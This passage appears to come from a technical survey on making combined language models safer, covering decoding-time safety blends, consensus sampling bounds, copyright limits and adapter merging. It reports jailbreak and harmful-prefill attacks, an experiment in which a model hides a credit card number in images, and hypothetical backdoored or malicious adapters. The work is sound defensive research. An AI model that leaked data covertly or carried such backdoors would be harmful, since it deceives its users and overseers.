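Two tokens can have such a large effect because ordinary safety training acts mainly on the start of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues named this "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They found that most of the KL divergence between safety-trained models and versions without safety training lay in the first few tokens. They also found that making a model without safety training more likely to begin with a simple refusal made it about as safe as a safety-trained one.

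*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation based on how models learn. A language model tends to continue in line with the text so far, so once a refusal has begun, its remaining words are already probable and training changes them little. Standard training on example texts raises the correct token's logit in proportion to one minus the token's current probability. If "Sorry" has probability 0.1 at the start, this factor is 0.9. If "can't" already has probability 0.99 after "I'm sorry, but I", the factor is 0.01, which is 90 times smaller.

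This tendency toward consistency also makes shallow training fragile. If an answer already has a harmful opening that extends past the tokens training changed, the model will probably continue harmfully. Wang and colleagues tested SafeDecoding in this situation by starting each answer with 10, 20 or 40 harmful tokens. It made little difference, because the adapter's two tokens came after the harmful opening. Llama 2 completed 33–35% of the answers harmfully both with SafeDecoding and without a defence. For Vicuna, the range was 65–69% with SafeDecoding and 66–69% without a defence.

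In *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) found that the early change can be a general bias towards refusing. They gave a model 500 prompts of random words before and after safety training and compared the logits for the first 20 tokens of the answer. Training had raised the logits of words such as "Unfortunately" even though the prompts contained no request. Removing nearly 2,000 training examples whose answers began with such words did not get rid of the bias. An adapter trained only on refusals would presumably have a similar bias, which fits the poor MT-Bench score of Xu and colleagues' adapter when used alone.

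Safety training can change more than the first few tokens of an answer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. The trained model's divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the reasoning and the answer on harmful requests, but stayed low on general requests. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains the model to assess the request first and then produce a token that records its decision. The divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision and fades afterwards. A blend that stopped after two tokens would probably not work on either model, because it would end long before the model had decided whether to help.

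### Conflicting results from later tests

The benefit of SafeDecoding varies across later tests. Tran and colleagues tested it with the original settings of two tokens, five candidates and a = 3. The blend preserved helpfulness but improved safety "only slightly", and its safety score for requests about adult content remained very low. They had chosen that category because earlier safety methods did particularly badly on it. They show the comparison only as a chart.

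Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *SAFEINFER*, got much better results from SafeDecoding with Llama 2. On six sets of plainly worded harmful questions, the share of harmful answers ranged from 12.5% to 49.1% without a defence and from 2.8% to 9.1% with SafeDecoding. These rates aren't comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, who found 2% harmful answers from undefended Llama 2 on a collection of questions where Banerjee and colleagues found 49.1%. Xu and colleagues ran the model with a long instruction to be safe and counted refusal phrases, which may explain some of the difference.

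The choice of adapter probably explains part of the disagreement. Tran and colleagues used a second model trained on human judgements about which of two answers was safer, rather than on a few dozen refusals. Much of such a model's effect on safety may come after the second token.

*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. On three jailbreaks, undefended Vicuna gave harmful answers 96%, 76% and 86% of the time. SafeDecoding with its original kind of adapter cut this to 0%, 4% and 0%. When Shen and colleagues replaced that adapter with a LoRA trained on data meant to help models recover from harmful openings, the rates were 46%, 62% and 30%. A developer who already has a good safety adapter therefore can't assume that it will work in a two-token blend, because it has to make its difference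 in those two tokens.

### Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding

Wang and colleagues designed their method, SSD, to keep the safety model active throughout the answer. Running a second large model for every token would be slow, so they replaced the adapted model with a small one, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights. They trained it to stop harmful answers that have already begun. The small model must share the large model's vocabulary so that the system can combine their probabilities.

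The small model also speeds up generation through speculative sampling. It drafts several tokens, and the large model processes all of them in one pass. In SSD, the system accepts or replaces the drafted tokens so that the result matches the blend, rather than the large model's own output as in ordinary speculative sampling.

How often the blend accepts the drafted tokens gives the system a warning signal. On harmless requests the models mostly agree, whereas on harmful ones the small model tries to refuse and the large one doesn't. After each short run of tokens, the system checks the share of accepted drafts and switches between two modes:

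- With high agreement, it considers tokens that both models rank highly and uses a low weight, a = 0.3 for Llama 2. If none of the large model's top few tokens is on that shared list, it uses the large model's own candidates.
- With low agreement, it considers tokens that either model ranks highly and raises the weight to 0.8. A refusal can then get through even if the large model ranks it very low.

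For Llama 2, both weights are below 1, so the formula never produces negative values. For Vicuna, which had weaker safety training, Wang and colleagues used weights of 0.45 and 2.

When answers began with 10 to 40 tokens of harmful text, SSD cut the rate of harmful answers from 33–35% to 4–10% for Llama 2 and from 66–69% to 10–15% for Vicuna. Llama 2's wrong refusals on XSTest rose slightly, from 20.0% to 20.8% when scored by a judge model and from 26.8% to 30.4% when scored by counting refusal phrases. Generation took 8% less time for Vicuna and 29% less for the 13-billion-weight Llama 2.

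Performance fell on harder tasks. The larger Llama 2's score on school maths problems dropped from 32.3 to 26.5, compared with 31.5 under SafeDecoding. These scores measure word overlap with a reference solution, so they are only a rough guide to how many answers were correct. Still, a small model that is bad at maths seems a poor choice to blend in at every token of a calculation.

### Blending only where the models keep disagreeing

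Shen and colleagues try to limit that drawback by blending only at selected tokens. The "single neuron" in their title is a running total, kept outside the language model, of how much the large model and a small safety model disagree. At each token, the system adds half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities to a fraction of the previous total. If the new total reaches a threshold, the system blends the models for that token and resets the total to its starting value.

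For the "Sure" and "Sorry" example, the disagreement is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7. Suppose the system halves the old total at each token and adds the new disagreement, and the threshold is 1. Two such tokens in a row bring the total to 0.7 and then to 0.35 + 0.7 = 1.05, which triggers the blend. A constant disagreement of 0.3 would never trigger it, because the total would level off at 0.6.

Before the answer starts, the large model also rates the request from 0 to 10 on severity and three other aspects of risk. If the combined rating is above 5, the blend uses a weight of 0.9, and otherwise 0.1. In the example, "Sorry" would get a probability of 0.73 at the high weight but only 0.17 at the low one, where a greedy decoder would still begin with "Sure". A jailbreak that makes a request look innocent could therefore weaken the defence. With a fixed weight of 0.75 instead of the ratings, Vicuna's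 rate of harmful answers to three jailbreaks still stayed between 0% and 8%, but Shen and colleagues found that no single fixed weight gave both high safety and high usefulness.

The comparison covers newer models as well as Vicuna. In the table, "harmful" is the percentage of answers that are harmful after a 20-token harmful opening, and "maths" is the percentage of school maths problems solved correctly. "Harmless" is a score for handling harmless requests worded to look harmful, and higher is better.

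| Method | Vicuna: harmful | Vicuna: maths | Vicuna: harmless | Qwen3-8B: harmful | Qwen3-8B: maths | Qwen3-8B: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 21.5 | 79.2 | 2.7 | 93.2 | 60.0 |
| SafeDecoding | 67.3 | 10.5 | 49.9 | 13.3 | 82.3 | 49.9 |
| SSD | 32.1 | 13.6 | 66.2 | 0.9 | 93.3 | 46.1 |
| Single-neuron method | 3.9 | 17.8 | 65.0 | 1.2 | 93.3 | 45.1 |

SafeDecoding remained the strongest defence for Vicuna on the three jailbreaks, where the system controlled the answer from its first token. SSD allowed harmful answers in 24%, 28% and 10% of cases, and the single-neuron method in 4%, 6% and 2%. When an answer had already begun harmfully, the single-neuron method did best and SafeDecoding did worst, no better than no defence. SafeDecoding also roughly halved Vicuna's accuracy in maths, even though it affects only the first two tokens, so an unsuitable opening can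 evidently make the rest of a harmless answer worse too.

With SSD, 32.1% of Vicuna's answers were harmful here, compared with 10.3% in Wang and colleagues' own test, even though both teams used openings of the same length and TinyLlama as the safety model. Each team's figures for its own method should probably be treated as the favourable end of a range.

Shen and colleagues claim that their method reduces unsafe answers without increasing false refusals, but their results don't fully support this. For Llama 3.1, errors on XSTest rose from 15.6% to 21.8%, although SSD did worse at 31.6%. For Qwen3, the score on harmless requests fell by about 15 points. In return, harmful answers after a 20-token harmful opening fell by 1.5 points, and harmful answers to the most successful of the three jailbreaks fell from 26% to 8%. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often an operator expects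 such attacks compared with harmless questions that sound dangerous.

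## What can be proved about a blended model

Different teams got different results from the same safety blend because each test covers only certain models, attacks and settings. A proof can cover every prompt and attack if its assumptions hold. Researchers have proved several limits on what a combination of models can do, given what its components do. Most of these limits apply when the system combines the models over whole answers, and they usually become much weaker when it combines them token by token.

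Here, a model's risk on a prompt is the probability that its answer is in a given set of unsafe answers. The limits on risk hold for any such set, so the set doesn't need to be specified.

### Averaging the risk of two models

In a linear mixture of whole answers, one randomly chosen model writes each answer. With a weight of w on the adapted model,

risk of the mixture = (1 − w) × base risk + w × adapted risk

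Suppose the base model's risk is 0.1%, the adapted model's is 10%, and the adapted model writes a tenth of the answers (w = 0.1). The mixture's risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%, and almost all of it comes from the adapted model. The formula also holds for averages over many prompts, so a developer can use measured rates in it if the test prompts resemble those that users send.

This guarantee becomes much weaker when the system mixes the models at each token. The mixture gives each token at least 1 − w times its probability under the base model, so an answer of T tokens has at least (1 − w)^T times its base-model probability. For w = 0.1 and T = 100, that factor is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. Even if the base model's 100-token answers were always safe, this argument would guarantee only about a 0.003% chance of a safe answer from the mixture.

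No better guarantee is possible without further assumptions. Suppose a user asks for wiring instructions with 100 connections, each a single token. The base model follows an old colour code throughout, the adapted model follows a new one, and neither takes earlier tokens into account. Either code is safe on its own, but mixing them could put a live wire where an electrician expects a neutral one. The token-level mixture would combine the codes in more than 99.99% of its answers, although each model alone has zero risk. Real models are less prone to such contradictions, as noted earlier, but the proof can't rely on that.

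### Consensus sampling

In a linear mixture, a dangerous model affects the output in proportion to its weight. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a way to limit its influence without knowing which model is dangerous. The operator supplies k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe, and sets a maximum number of rounds, R.

1. The system picks one of the k models at random, and that model writes a complete answer.
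2. The system computes the probability of that answer under every model.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k.
4. If it rejects the answer, it starts again. After R rejections it abstains, which means that the user gets no answer.

If only one model gives a harmful answer a high probability, the s smallest probabilities are tiny and the system almost always rejects the answer. The overall risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

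Each round draws a given answer with probability equal to the average of its probabilities under all k models. That average cancels the denominator in step 3, so the round returns the answer with probability equal to the average of its s smallest probabilities. The chance of returning it within R rounds is at most R times as large. For any answer, the average of the s smallest probabilities can't exceed its average probability under the s safest models, so summing over all unsafe answers gives the bound.

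With two models and s = 1, a round returns each answer with the smaller of the two models' probabilities for it. In the earlier example, the base model gives "Sure" 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1, and the safety-adapted model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. A round returns "Sure" with probability 0.2 and "Sorry" with probability 0.1, so it succeeds 30% of the time. After five rounds the system abstains with probability 0.7^5, or about 0.17.

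Consensus sampling is a poor way to get more refusals. Over five rounds, the system outputs "Sure" 55% of the time, compared with 20% for the adapted model alone. The bound is five times 20%, or 100%, so it provides no limit. The method works better for rare faults. Suppose a downloaded adapter plants a certain security hole in 10% of programs, while the base model produces that hole in 0.001%. With five rounds, consensus sampling limits the risk to 0.005%, whereas an equal linear mixture would have a risk of about 5%.

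Abstaining makes a low limit possible. In the "Sure" and "Sorry" example, the smaller probabilities add up to 0.3. Any method that always answers must therefore make some answer at least 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as probable as one of the two models does, because its probabilities must sum to one. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that no other method can match theirs on both abstention and worst-case risk.

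One test of consensus sampling used hidden messages in pictures, with three sources built from the image model Janus-Pro-7B. Two produced ordinary pictures. The third hid an invented 20-digit credit card number in each picture without visibly changing it. A linear mixture would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 returned none on 30 prompts, though the true rate could still be as high as 12%. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. In this set-up a round should succeed half the time, so the theory predicts abstention rates of about 50%, 25%, 13% and 6%. The observed rates are compatible with these, given the small sample. The test was also easy, because both ordinary sources were the same model and so assigned every picture the same probability.

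A similar argument limits how much information dangerous models can leak through an answer. The output is the same as if the safe models wrote R candidates and the dangerous models could only influence which candidate the system returned, if any. With R = 3, there are four possible outcomes (one of the three candidates or none), so an answer can leak at most 2 bits. This limit applies to each request separately, so after 34 requests it no longer rules out leaking the credit card number, which took 67 bits.

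### When two models agree too little or too much

With two models and s = 1, the chance that a round succeeds is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. This overlap can be very small for long answers. Suppose that at each of 500 tokens, whatever came before, one model splits its probability 50–50 between two words and the other splits it 64–36. The overlap is then at most 0.64%, and the system would abstain more than half the time even after 100 rounds.

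Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that low overlap is a serious problem for current language models, even those trained the same way. They expect it to be less severe for short or tightly specified answers, such as a chemical formula or a yes or no. Good models also tend to continue a text in its existing style, so small differences in style don't necessarily accumulate as they do in the example.

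A base model and its adapted version share nearly all their weights, so their outputs probably overlap more than those of two unrelated models, and consensus sampling would abstain less often. But they are also more likely to share faults. Suppose someone planted a backdoor in the base model, so that a certain phrase makes it write insecure code. Training an adapter on legal letters would probably not remove it. Both models would then give the insecure code a high probability, and consensus sampling would accept it. The bound would still hold, but it would offer no protection because it would only limit the risk to five times an already high value.

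Jailbreaks present the same difficulty. Kalai and colleagues point out that some jailbreaks work on many models from different developers. A base model and its adapted version are presumably more alike than those models are. Developing models independently makes their faults more likely to be independent, but it also tends to reduce the overlap between the models.

The method is therefore most useful when the operator trusts the base model and worries about the adapter. It limits the risk on each prompt to R times the base model's risk. But it also rejects most answers that only the adapter makes likely, and those may be the reason for using the adapter. With s = 1, a malicious adapter can also force the system to abstain by putting all its probability on texts that the base model would never generate.

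### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version called Reliable Consensus Sampling that never abstains. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected answers. If every round fails, it shortlists up to s of them with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each shortlisted answer, it adds up the k − s largest model probabilities, then returns the answer with the highest total.

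Let Z be the chance that a round succeeds. The new bound is

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models + (1 − Z)^R × risk of the fallback

The proof puts no useful limit on the fallback's risk. In the downloaded-adapter example, if Z were 0.3, the first term would be 0.005% after five rounds and the second could be as high as 17%. More rounds would reduce the second term but increase the first. The paper treats the second term as negligible for large R, but this assumption fails if the overlap is very small. Its safety guarantee also requires fewer than half of the models to be unsafe, so with a base model and one adapted model, both must be safe.

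In the experiments, the new method returned more answers from safe models than ordinary consensus sampling did, but also more from unsafe ones. When fewer than half of the models were unsafe, its "safe rate", the share of requests answered by a safe model, was 82.9%, compared with 20.4% for ordinary consensus sampling. This rate doesn't measure whether the answers were harmful, and it counts every abstention as a failure. Ordinary consensus sampling abstained 71.8% of the time. By subtraction, unsafe models answered 7.8% of requests under ordinary consensus sampling and 17.1% under the new method. When the unsafe models colluded, the figures were 15.6% and 32.1%. An operator who would rather give no answer than one from an unsafe model should prefer ordinary consensus sampling.

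### Limiting copies of protected text

Consensus sampling grew out of work on copyright. A model whose training data included a novel may reproduce pages of it. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare such a model with a "safe" one that had no access to the novel. They call a model k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its output diverges from the safe model's by at most k bits. (This k is unrelated to the number of models above.)

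Under the strictest version, a model can be at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to give any particular answer. The same limit therefore applies to its total probability of giving an answer that counts as a copy. If k is 10 and the safe model would write a certain page by chance once in 10^30 answers, the other model would write it at most about once in 10^27.

To build such a model, a developer splits the training data in two so that each protected work appears in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The combined model gives each answer a probability proportional to the smaller of the probabilities that the two models assign it. If these smaller values sum to Z over all answers, the combined model divides each by Z, so no answer is more than 1/Z times as probable as it is under either model. Because one of the two models never saw a given protected work, the combined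 model is near access-free with k = log₂(1/Z). Consensus sampling with two models, s = 1 and unlimited rounds gives the same distribution.

Suppose each model has memorised a different poem and recites it half the time, and the two models otherwise behave identically. Neither can produce the other's poem, so the smaller probability of each poem is zero, and the combined model never recites either. The probabilities of the remaining answers sum to 0.5, which gives k = 1. An equal linear mixture would recite one of the two poems half the time.

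An equal geometric mixture of whole answers also removes both poems. Vyas and colleagues prove a limit on its KL divergence from the safe model, but KL divergence is an average over answers. A limit on copying follows only if the ratio between the two models' probabilities is rarely far from its typical value.

Calculating the smaller probability of every possible answer is infeasible for long texts, so Vyas and colleagues also describe a method that only needs to draw answers and compute their probabilities. It draws from a starting model, which can be trained on all the data. If an answer is more than 2^k times as probable under that model as under at least one of the safe models, the method rejects it and draws again. If it accepts half the answers at k = 5, the resulting model is near access-free with a bound of 6 bits, or a factor of 64.

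Applying the rule at each token would be simpler, but the factors multiply across tokens. If the smaller probabilities sum to 0.9 at each of 100 tokens, an answer could be about 38,000 times as probable under the blended model as under the safe model.

The base model can serve as the safe model for works that appear only in the adapter's training data. For example, a publisher could train an adapter on unpublished manuscripts and combine the adapted model with the base model using the minimum rule. If the base model had already trained on one of the manuscripts, it would not be a safe model for that work, so the proof would not cover it. The same problem arises if long quotations from a work remain in both halves of a split dataset.

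The definition also permits some copying. If a user pastes a protected text into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, the safe model will repeat it too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it with pasting text into a word processor.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) raises a more serious objection by proving that a model can satisfy the definition and still enable verbatim copying. The definition gives no guarantee over many prompts, or even for one prompt derived from a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. If someone asks for a poem one line at a time and each answer can diverge by 10 bits, 50 answers can diverge by 500 bits in total. According to Kalai and colleagues, later methods such as CP-Fuse (Abad et al., 2025), which fuse the models adaptively, are more practical.

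### Combining changes that do not overlap

Near access-freeness and consensus sampling restrict what a combination can produce. A different question is when a combination keeps the skills of all its components. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, studied this for image models, using the formula

composed(y) = base(y) × [adapted₁(y) / base(y)] × [adapted₂(y) / base(y)] × … / Z

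The goal is a projective composition, in which each model determines its own aspect of the output. If one model draws a particular dog and another paints in oils, the composition should show that dog in the second model's style.

The formula provably achieves this under the following conditions:

- Each adapted model changes only its own part of the output, and the parts don't overlap.
- Everywhere else, it has the same distribution as the base model.
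- The parts are statistically independent of each other.

Under these conditions, everything outside the adapted model's own part cancels in the ratio adapted/base. Multiplying by this ratio therefore replaces the base model's distribution for that part with the adapted model's and leaves the rest unchanged.

Bradley and colleagues tested this on simple scenes with up to nine objects. Each component model drew one object at a fixed place. When the base model drew an empty background, the composition could place several objects correctly, but it did worse with more objects. They attribute this to shadows and objects hiding one another, both of which violate the conditions. When the base model instead drew one object at a random place, the composition failed and often contained no objects. The choice of base model can therefore matter as much as the choice of adapters.

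The changes may affect separate features, such as style and content, rather than separate areas of the picture. The formula is still correct even if nobody can identify those features. With separate features, however, the usual denoising process is not guaranteed to produce samples from the composition. In one test, yellow combined well with blue, cyan and magenta but not with red or green. In theory all of these pairs should have worked, but more sophisticated sampling methods also failed with red and green.

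Kumar and colleagues extended the result to language models, where the formula applies to next-token probabilities. Their letter-replacement models, described earlier, meet the conditions because they change different letters. The experiment used small transformers trained on 16-character strings, one to change A to K and the other to change M to B. The composition made both changes correctly in every unseen string tested.

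In a second theorem, where each skill applies can depend on the text so far. In a trigonometric proof, for example, one specialised model might apply sin²(x) + cos²(x) = 1, another might apply sec²(x) − tan²(x) = 1, and the base model might do the algebra in between. The theorem still requires that at most one specialised model differs from the base model at any token.

With only one adapter, the formula reduces to base × adapted/base, which is the adapted model. An operator in this case gains nothing by using the formula.

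Two adapters that change the same token's probability can amplify each other's effect. Suppose the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.5, and each adapter raises it to 0.8 and scales all other tokens by the same factor. The formula then gives "Sorry" a weight of 0.5 × (0.8/0.5)² = 1.28 and the other tokens a combined weight of 0.5 × (0.2/0.5)² = 0.08, so the composed probability of "Sorry" is 1.28/1.36, or 0.94. With five such adapters it would be 0.999. That might make sense if each adapter had learned something different about the request, but not if all five had learned the same tendency to apologise.

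Kumar and colleagues also combined two published versions of Gemma 2 2B, one specialised in maths and the other in coding. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Test | Base | Coding model | Maths model | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| MATH (maths) | 16.3 | 16.7 | 25.5 | 24.2 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 3.7 | 24.4 | 13.4 | 30.5 |
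| MBPP+ (coding) | 33.9 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 39.4 |

The composition did better than the coding model at coding and kept most of the maths model's skill. The maths model also raised the HumanEval+ score from 3.7% to 13.4%, so the two models' changes evidently overlapped, and the theorem doesn't fully explain the result. The overlap may have helped here. When the researchers added more specialised models, performance dropped sharply and the composition often produced gibberish after what looked like a complete program. They suspect that the models differed in when to stop generating text.

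The formula resembles adding up several adapters' weight changes. In a linear network, the two would change the logits in the same way. Real networks aren't linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to merged adapters.

### Limits on probabilities and limits on harm

A combination can meet the conditions of one of these theorems exactly and still give dangerous advice. Suppose a base model recommends one tablet every eight hours, for a medicine with a limit of ten tablets a day. One adapter changes "one" to "two", and another changes "eight" to "four". With either adapter alone, the model recommends six tablets a day, which is safe. The changes don't overlap, so their composition is correct by Bradley and colleagues' definition, but the combined model recommends twelve tablets a day.

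Consensus sampling would never return that answer, because none of the three models gives it any probability. It would abstain, since the three always produce different answers. Projective composition is attractive because it can produce outputs that no component would, but for the same reason, the components' risks place no general limit on the composition's risk.

A limit on the risk of a single answer also gives a weaker guarantee over a long task. If an agent makes 1,000 calls to a model and each has at most a 0.005% risk of an unsafe answer, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is at most 5%. In the example of the downloaded adapter, the 0.005% limit assumes that the base model's risk stays at 0.001% on every prompt, including prompts that contain text from the adapted model. A test on the base model's own conversations wouldn't establish this. Harm can also come from a series of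 answers that are each acceptable, such as harmless-looking steps towards a dangerous procedure. Kalai and colleagues state that their definition of risk doesn't cover harms that arise over several interactions.

The component risks are also estimates. To show with 95% confidence that a model's risk is below 0.001%, a developer would need about 300,000 test answers without a failure. With 800 such answers, the upper limit on the risk is the 0.4% calculated earlier. Five rounds of consensus sampling raise that limit to about 2%, or 20,000 unsafe answers per million requests.

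## Combining several adapters

Blending and consensus sampling both run at least two models for every answer. To combine the skills of several adapters, people usually add the adapters' weight changes together, so that only one model has to run. The merged model was never itself trained, and the proof about non-overlapping changes doesn't cover merged weights, so the evidence about such sums is mostly experimental. In tests, models merged by plain addition have lost skills that the base model had. Choosing adapters separately for each request can avoid much of that loss, but a badly chosen adapter can give worse results than using none.

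### Sums and averages

An operator can combine two adapters, with weights w₁ and w₂, by adding their weight changes to the base weights or by adding their outputs at each layer:

(W + w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂) x = W x + w₁B₁(A₁x) + w₂B₂(A₂x)

The two sides are equal for the same reason that merging a single adapter is exact. The left side suits a fixed combination, while the right side lets the weights vary between requests.

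Some methods combine the factors A and B separately instead. According to *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, a method called LoraHub computes

W x + (w₁B₁ + w₂B₂)(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂) x

Expanding (w₁B₁ + w₂B₂)(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂) gives w₁²B₁A₁ + w₂²B₂A₂ plus the cross terms w₁w₂(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁). The cross terms connect one adapter's input directions to the other's output directions, a pairing that neither adapter's training produced.

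Suppose a layer has a single input and a single output. One adapter has the factors (1, 1) and the other has (−1, −1). Both products are 1, so the two adapters do the same thing. Averaging their weight changes gives 1, but averaging their factors gives (0, 0), which leaves the base model with no adapter. Larger adapters have the same ambiguity in more forms, because mixing the r directions in A and undoing the mixing in B leaves the product unchanged. Two training runs could therefore learn the same weight change and still give a bad result when their factors are averaged. LoraHub fits its combination weights to a few examples of the new task, which should help it avoid the worst cases.

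This may explain why papers disagree about which method works better. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* states that combining outputs beats combining parameters. The two methods are algebraically equivalent if they use the same weights and add whole weight changes, so the advantage presumably comes from comparisons that averaged factors or used different weights. In *LoRA on the Go*, Lee, Das and colleagues (2025) compared adding outputs with fusing the weight changes and found similar scores on all five groups of tasks they tried.

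### Interference and its remedies

Each adapter was trained with no other adapter active. When the adapters' weight changes are added together, every adapter acts on every input, including inputs unlike its training data. Later layers also receive inputs that the other adapters have altered in earlier layers. Researchers call the resulting loss of skill "interference".

The remedies are easiest to compare on a single weight. Suppose four adapters would change it by +0.006, +0.003, −0.002 and +0.001, so a plain sum changes it by +0.008.

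Uniform scaling, also called task arithmetic, multiplies every adapter's change by the same number. With a factor of 0.5, the weight changes by +4 instead of +8. The combined change keeps its direction but is half as large. As with a single adapter, halving the weight change does not necessarily halve the effect.

TIES sets each adapter's smallest changes to zero, then picks the sign with the larger total for each weight and averages the changes that have that sign. For example, suppose four adapters change a weight by +6, +3, +1 and −2, and trimming removes the +1. The positive changes then total 9 and the negative ones 2, so TIES changes the weight by the average of +6 and +3, which is +4.5. This resolves the conflict over the sign, but the change is also smaller than the plain sum of +8, so some of the benefit may come from shrinking the changes.

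DARE deletes a random share of each adapter's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it deletes half and doubles the rest, the weight in the example could change by anything from −4 to +20, with an average of +8, the same as for the plain sum. Fewer adapters affect each weight, but the expected total is no smaller, so there is little reason to expect DARE alone to fix a sum that is too strong.

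Orthogonal methods give each adapter its own directions. One version does this during merging by removing the part of each new weight change that lies along output directions earlier adapters already use. For example, if an earlier adapter writes along (1, 0) and a new one would write (3, 4), the method keeps only (0, 4). This leaves the first adapter unchanged, but later ones lose more. Other versions enforce the separation during training, which excludes most ready-made adapters. A layer with 4,096 outputs can fit at most 256 rank-16 adapters without overlap. Even adapters with separate directions can affect each other, because later layers combine those directions nonlinearly.

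### An audit of public adapters

Some apparent interference comes from defective or unsuitable adapters. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) applied two checks to adapters from the Hugging Face Hub, a public library of models. The base model named in the adapter's configuration file had to match the intended one exactly, and the Frobenius norm of the adapter's total weight change had to be above 1.

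A random sample of Hub search results included 40 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 40 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Only 6 of the 80 (7.5%) passed, all of them for Llama. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 (66%) named a different base model and 11 (18%) had a norm close to zero. Pass rates for three other models were between 7.5% and 12.5%.

The audit measures the risk for someone who searches the Hub by model name and attaches an adapter from the results. It doesn't show that two thirds of public adapters are broken, because an adapter for version 0.2 of Mistral counts as a mismatch here but may work perfectly on that version. The sample also reflects how the Hub ranks its search results.

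The norm threshold is somewhat arbitrary too. Aharon and colleagues write that they would have accepted and rejected the same candidates with any threshold from 0.1 to 1.5, but one adapter they accepted has a norm of 1.07 and would fail at 1.5. The clearest failure, a supposed coding adapter, had a norm of 0.02, far below both limits. On ten test prompts, adding it never changed the model's most probable next token.

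Aharon and colleagues then summed four adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All four had passed, and they covered maths, coding, general language tasks and medicine. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on school maths (GSM8K), short programs (HumanEval) and harder maths (MATH-500). MagMax, another method of combining adapters, keeps only the largest change that any adapter makes to each weight.

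| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 70.7 | 62.8 | 15.4 |
| Plain sum | 60.3 | 44.5 | 14.2 |
| Scaling by 0.5 | 70.5 | 56.1 | 17.0 |
| TIES | 71.2 | 54.3 | 17.2 |
| DARE | 62.2 | 45.7 | 14.4 |
| MagMax | 68.5 | 52.4 | 16.8 |

The plain sum lowered scores by about 10.5 points on GSM8K and 18.3 on HumanEval. Scaling by 0.5 restored the GSM8K score but left HumanEval 6.7 points below the base model. That remaining gap could be partly chance, because HumanEval has only 164 problems and each score has a standard error of nearly 4 points. DARE was hardly better than the plain sum, as one would expect from a method that leaves the average unchanged.

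A combination that only matches the base model has avoided damage but gained nothing. None of the four adapters clearly improved GSM8K when used alone. The maths adapter lowered the score by 4.7 points, the general one by 5.3, and the coding one by 2.2 in a later run, while the medical adapter raised it by 1.6, which is within the noise. These effects add up to −10.6, almost exactly the loss from the plain sum, so the GSM8K result is what one would expect if the adapters' separate effects added up without any special conflict between them. In a coefficient search on 200 practice problems, subtracting the maths adapter at half strength worked best. On the full test this scored 67.2%, better than the plain sum but worse than scaling all the adapters by 0.5.

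The effects didn't add up in the same way on Mistral. The maths adapter raised GSM8K by 2.9 points and a general adapter lowered it by 13.3, but adding the two adapters together lowered it by only 5.1. Scaling by 0.5 again came close to the base model, at 0.6 points below it. Testing each adapter alone is therefore useful, but it doesn't reliably predict the score of the combination.

### The adapter for the wrong base

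One adapter that failed the audit was listed on the Hub as suitable for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file listed Llama 3 as its base. Its matrices fit both models, so it loaded without an error. In a new set of runs, Aharon and colleagues found that the plain sum of the four accepted adapters lowered the GSM8K score by 9.2 points. Replacing two of the four with this adapter and the nearly empty coding adapter increased the drop to 21.7 points. Adding the wrong-base adapter to all four increased it to 32.7 points, whereas adding the nearly empty one to all four changed the score by only 0.3 points.

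Researchers comparing merging methods could easily mistake such damage for interference. The orthogonal method described above scored 2.0 points higher than the plain sum with the accepted adapters and 3.2 points higher with the defective pair swapped in. Removing that pair raised the score by 12.4 points under the plain sum and about 11 under the orthogonal method, so in this test the choice of adapters mattered far more than the choice of method.

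The experiment doesn't prove that the mismatch itself caused the damage. The wrong-base adapter had a norm of 46, nearly three times that of the largest accepted adapter, and it might have lowered maths scores on Llama 3 as well. Running it alone on both versions would help distinguish between the two explanations.

A quick test of behaviour would not have revealed the problem. On the ten short prompts, the adapter produced coherent text, and its KL divergence from the base model was 0.10, between the accepted adapters' values of 0.01 and 0.42. The configuration file showed the mismatch immediately. Aharon and colleagues note that *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026), which reuses about 1,000 public adapters for the same Llama model, screened them only for matrices of the wrong shape and invalid numbers. That screening can't detect an adapter trained on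 a different model with the same dimensions.

### Choosing adapters for each request

An operator who doesn't want every adapter to act on every request can let the system choose. Lee and colleagues do this with a method called LoGo, which needs no training or labelled examples:

1. The system attaches all the available adapters and runs the user's prompt through the model once.
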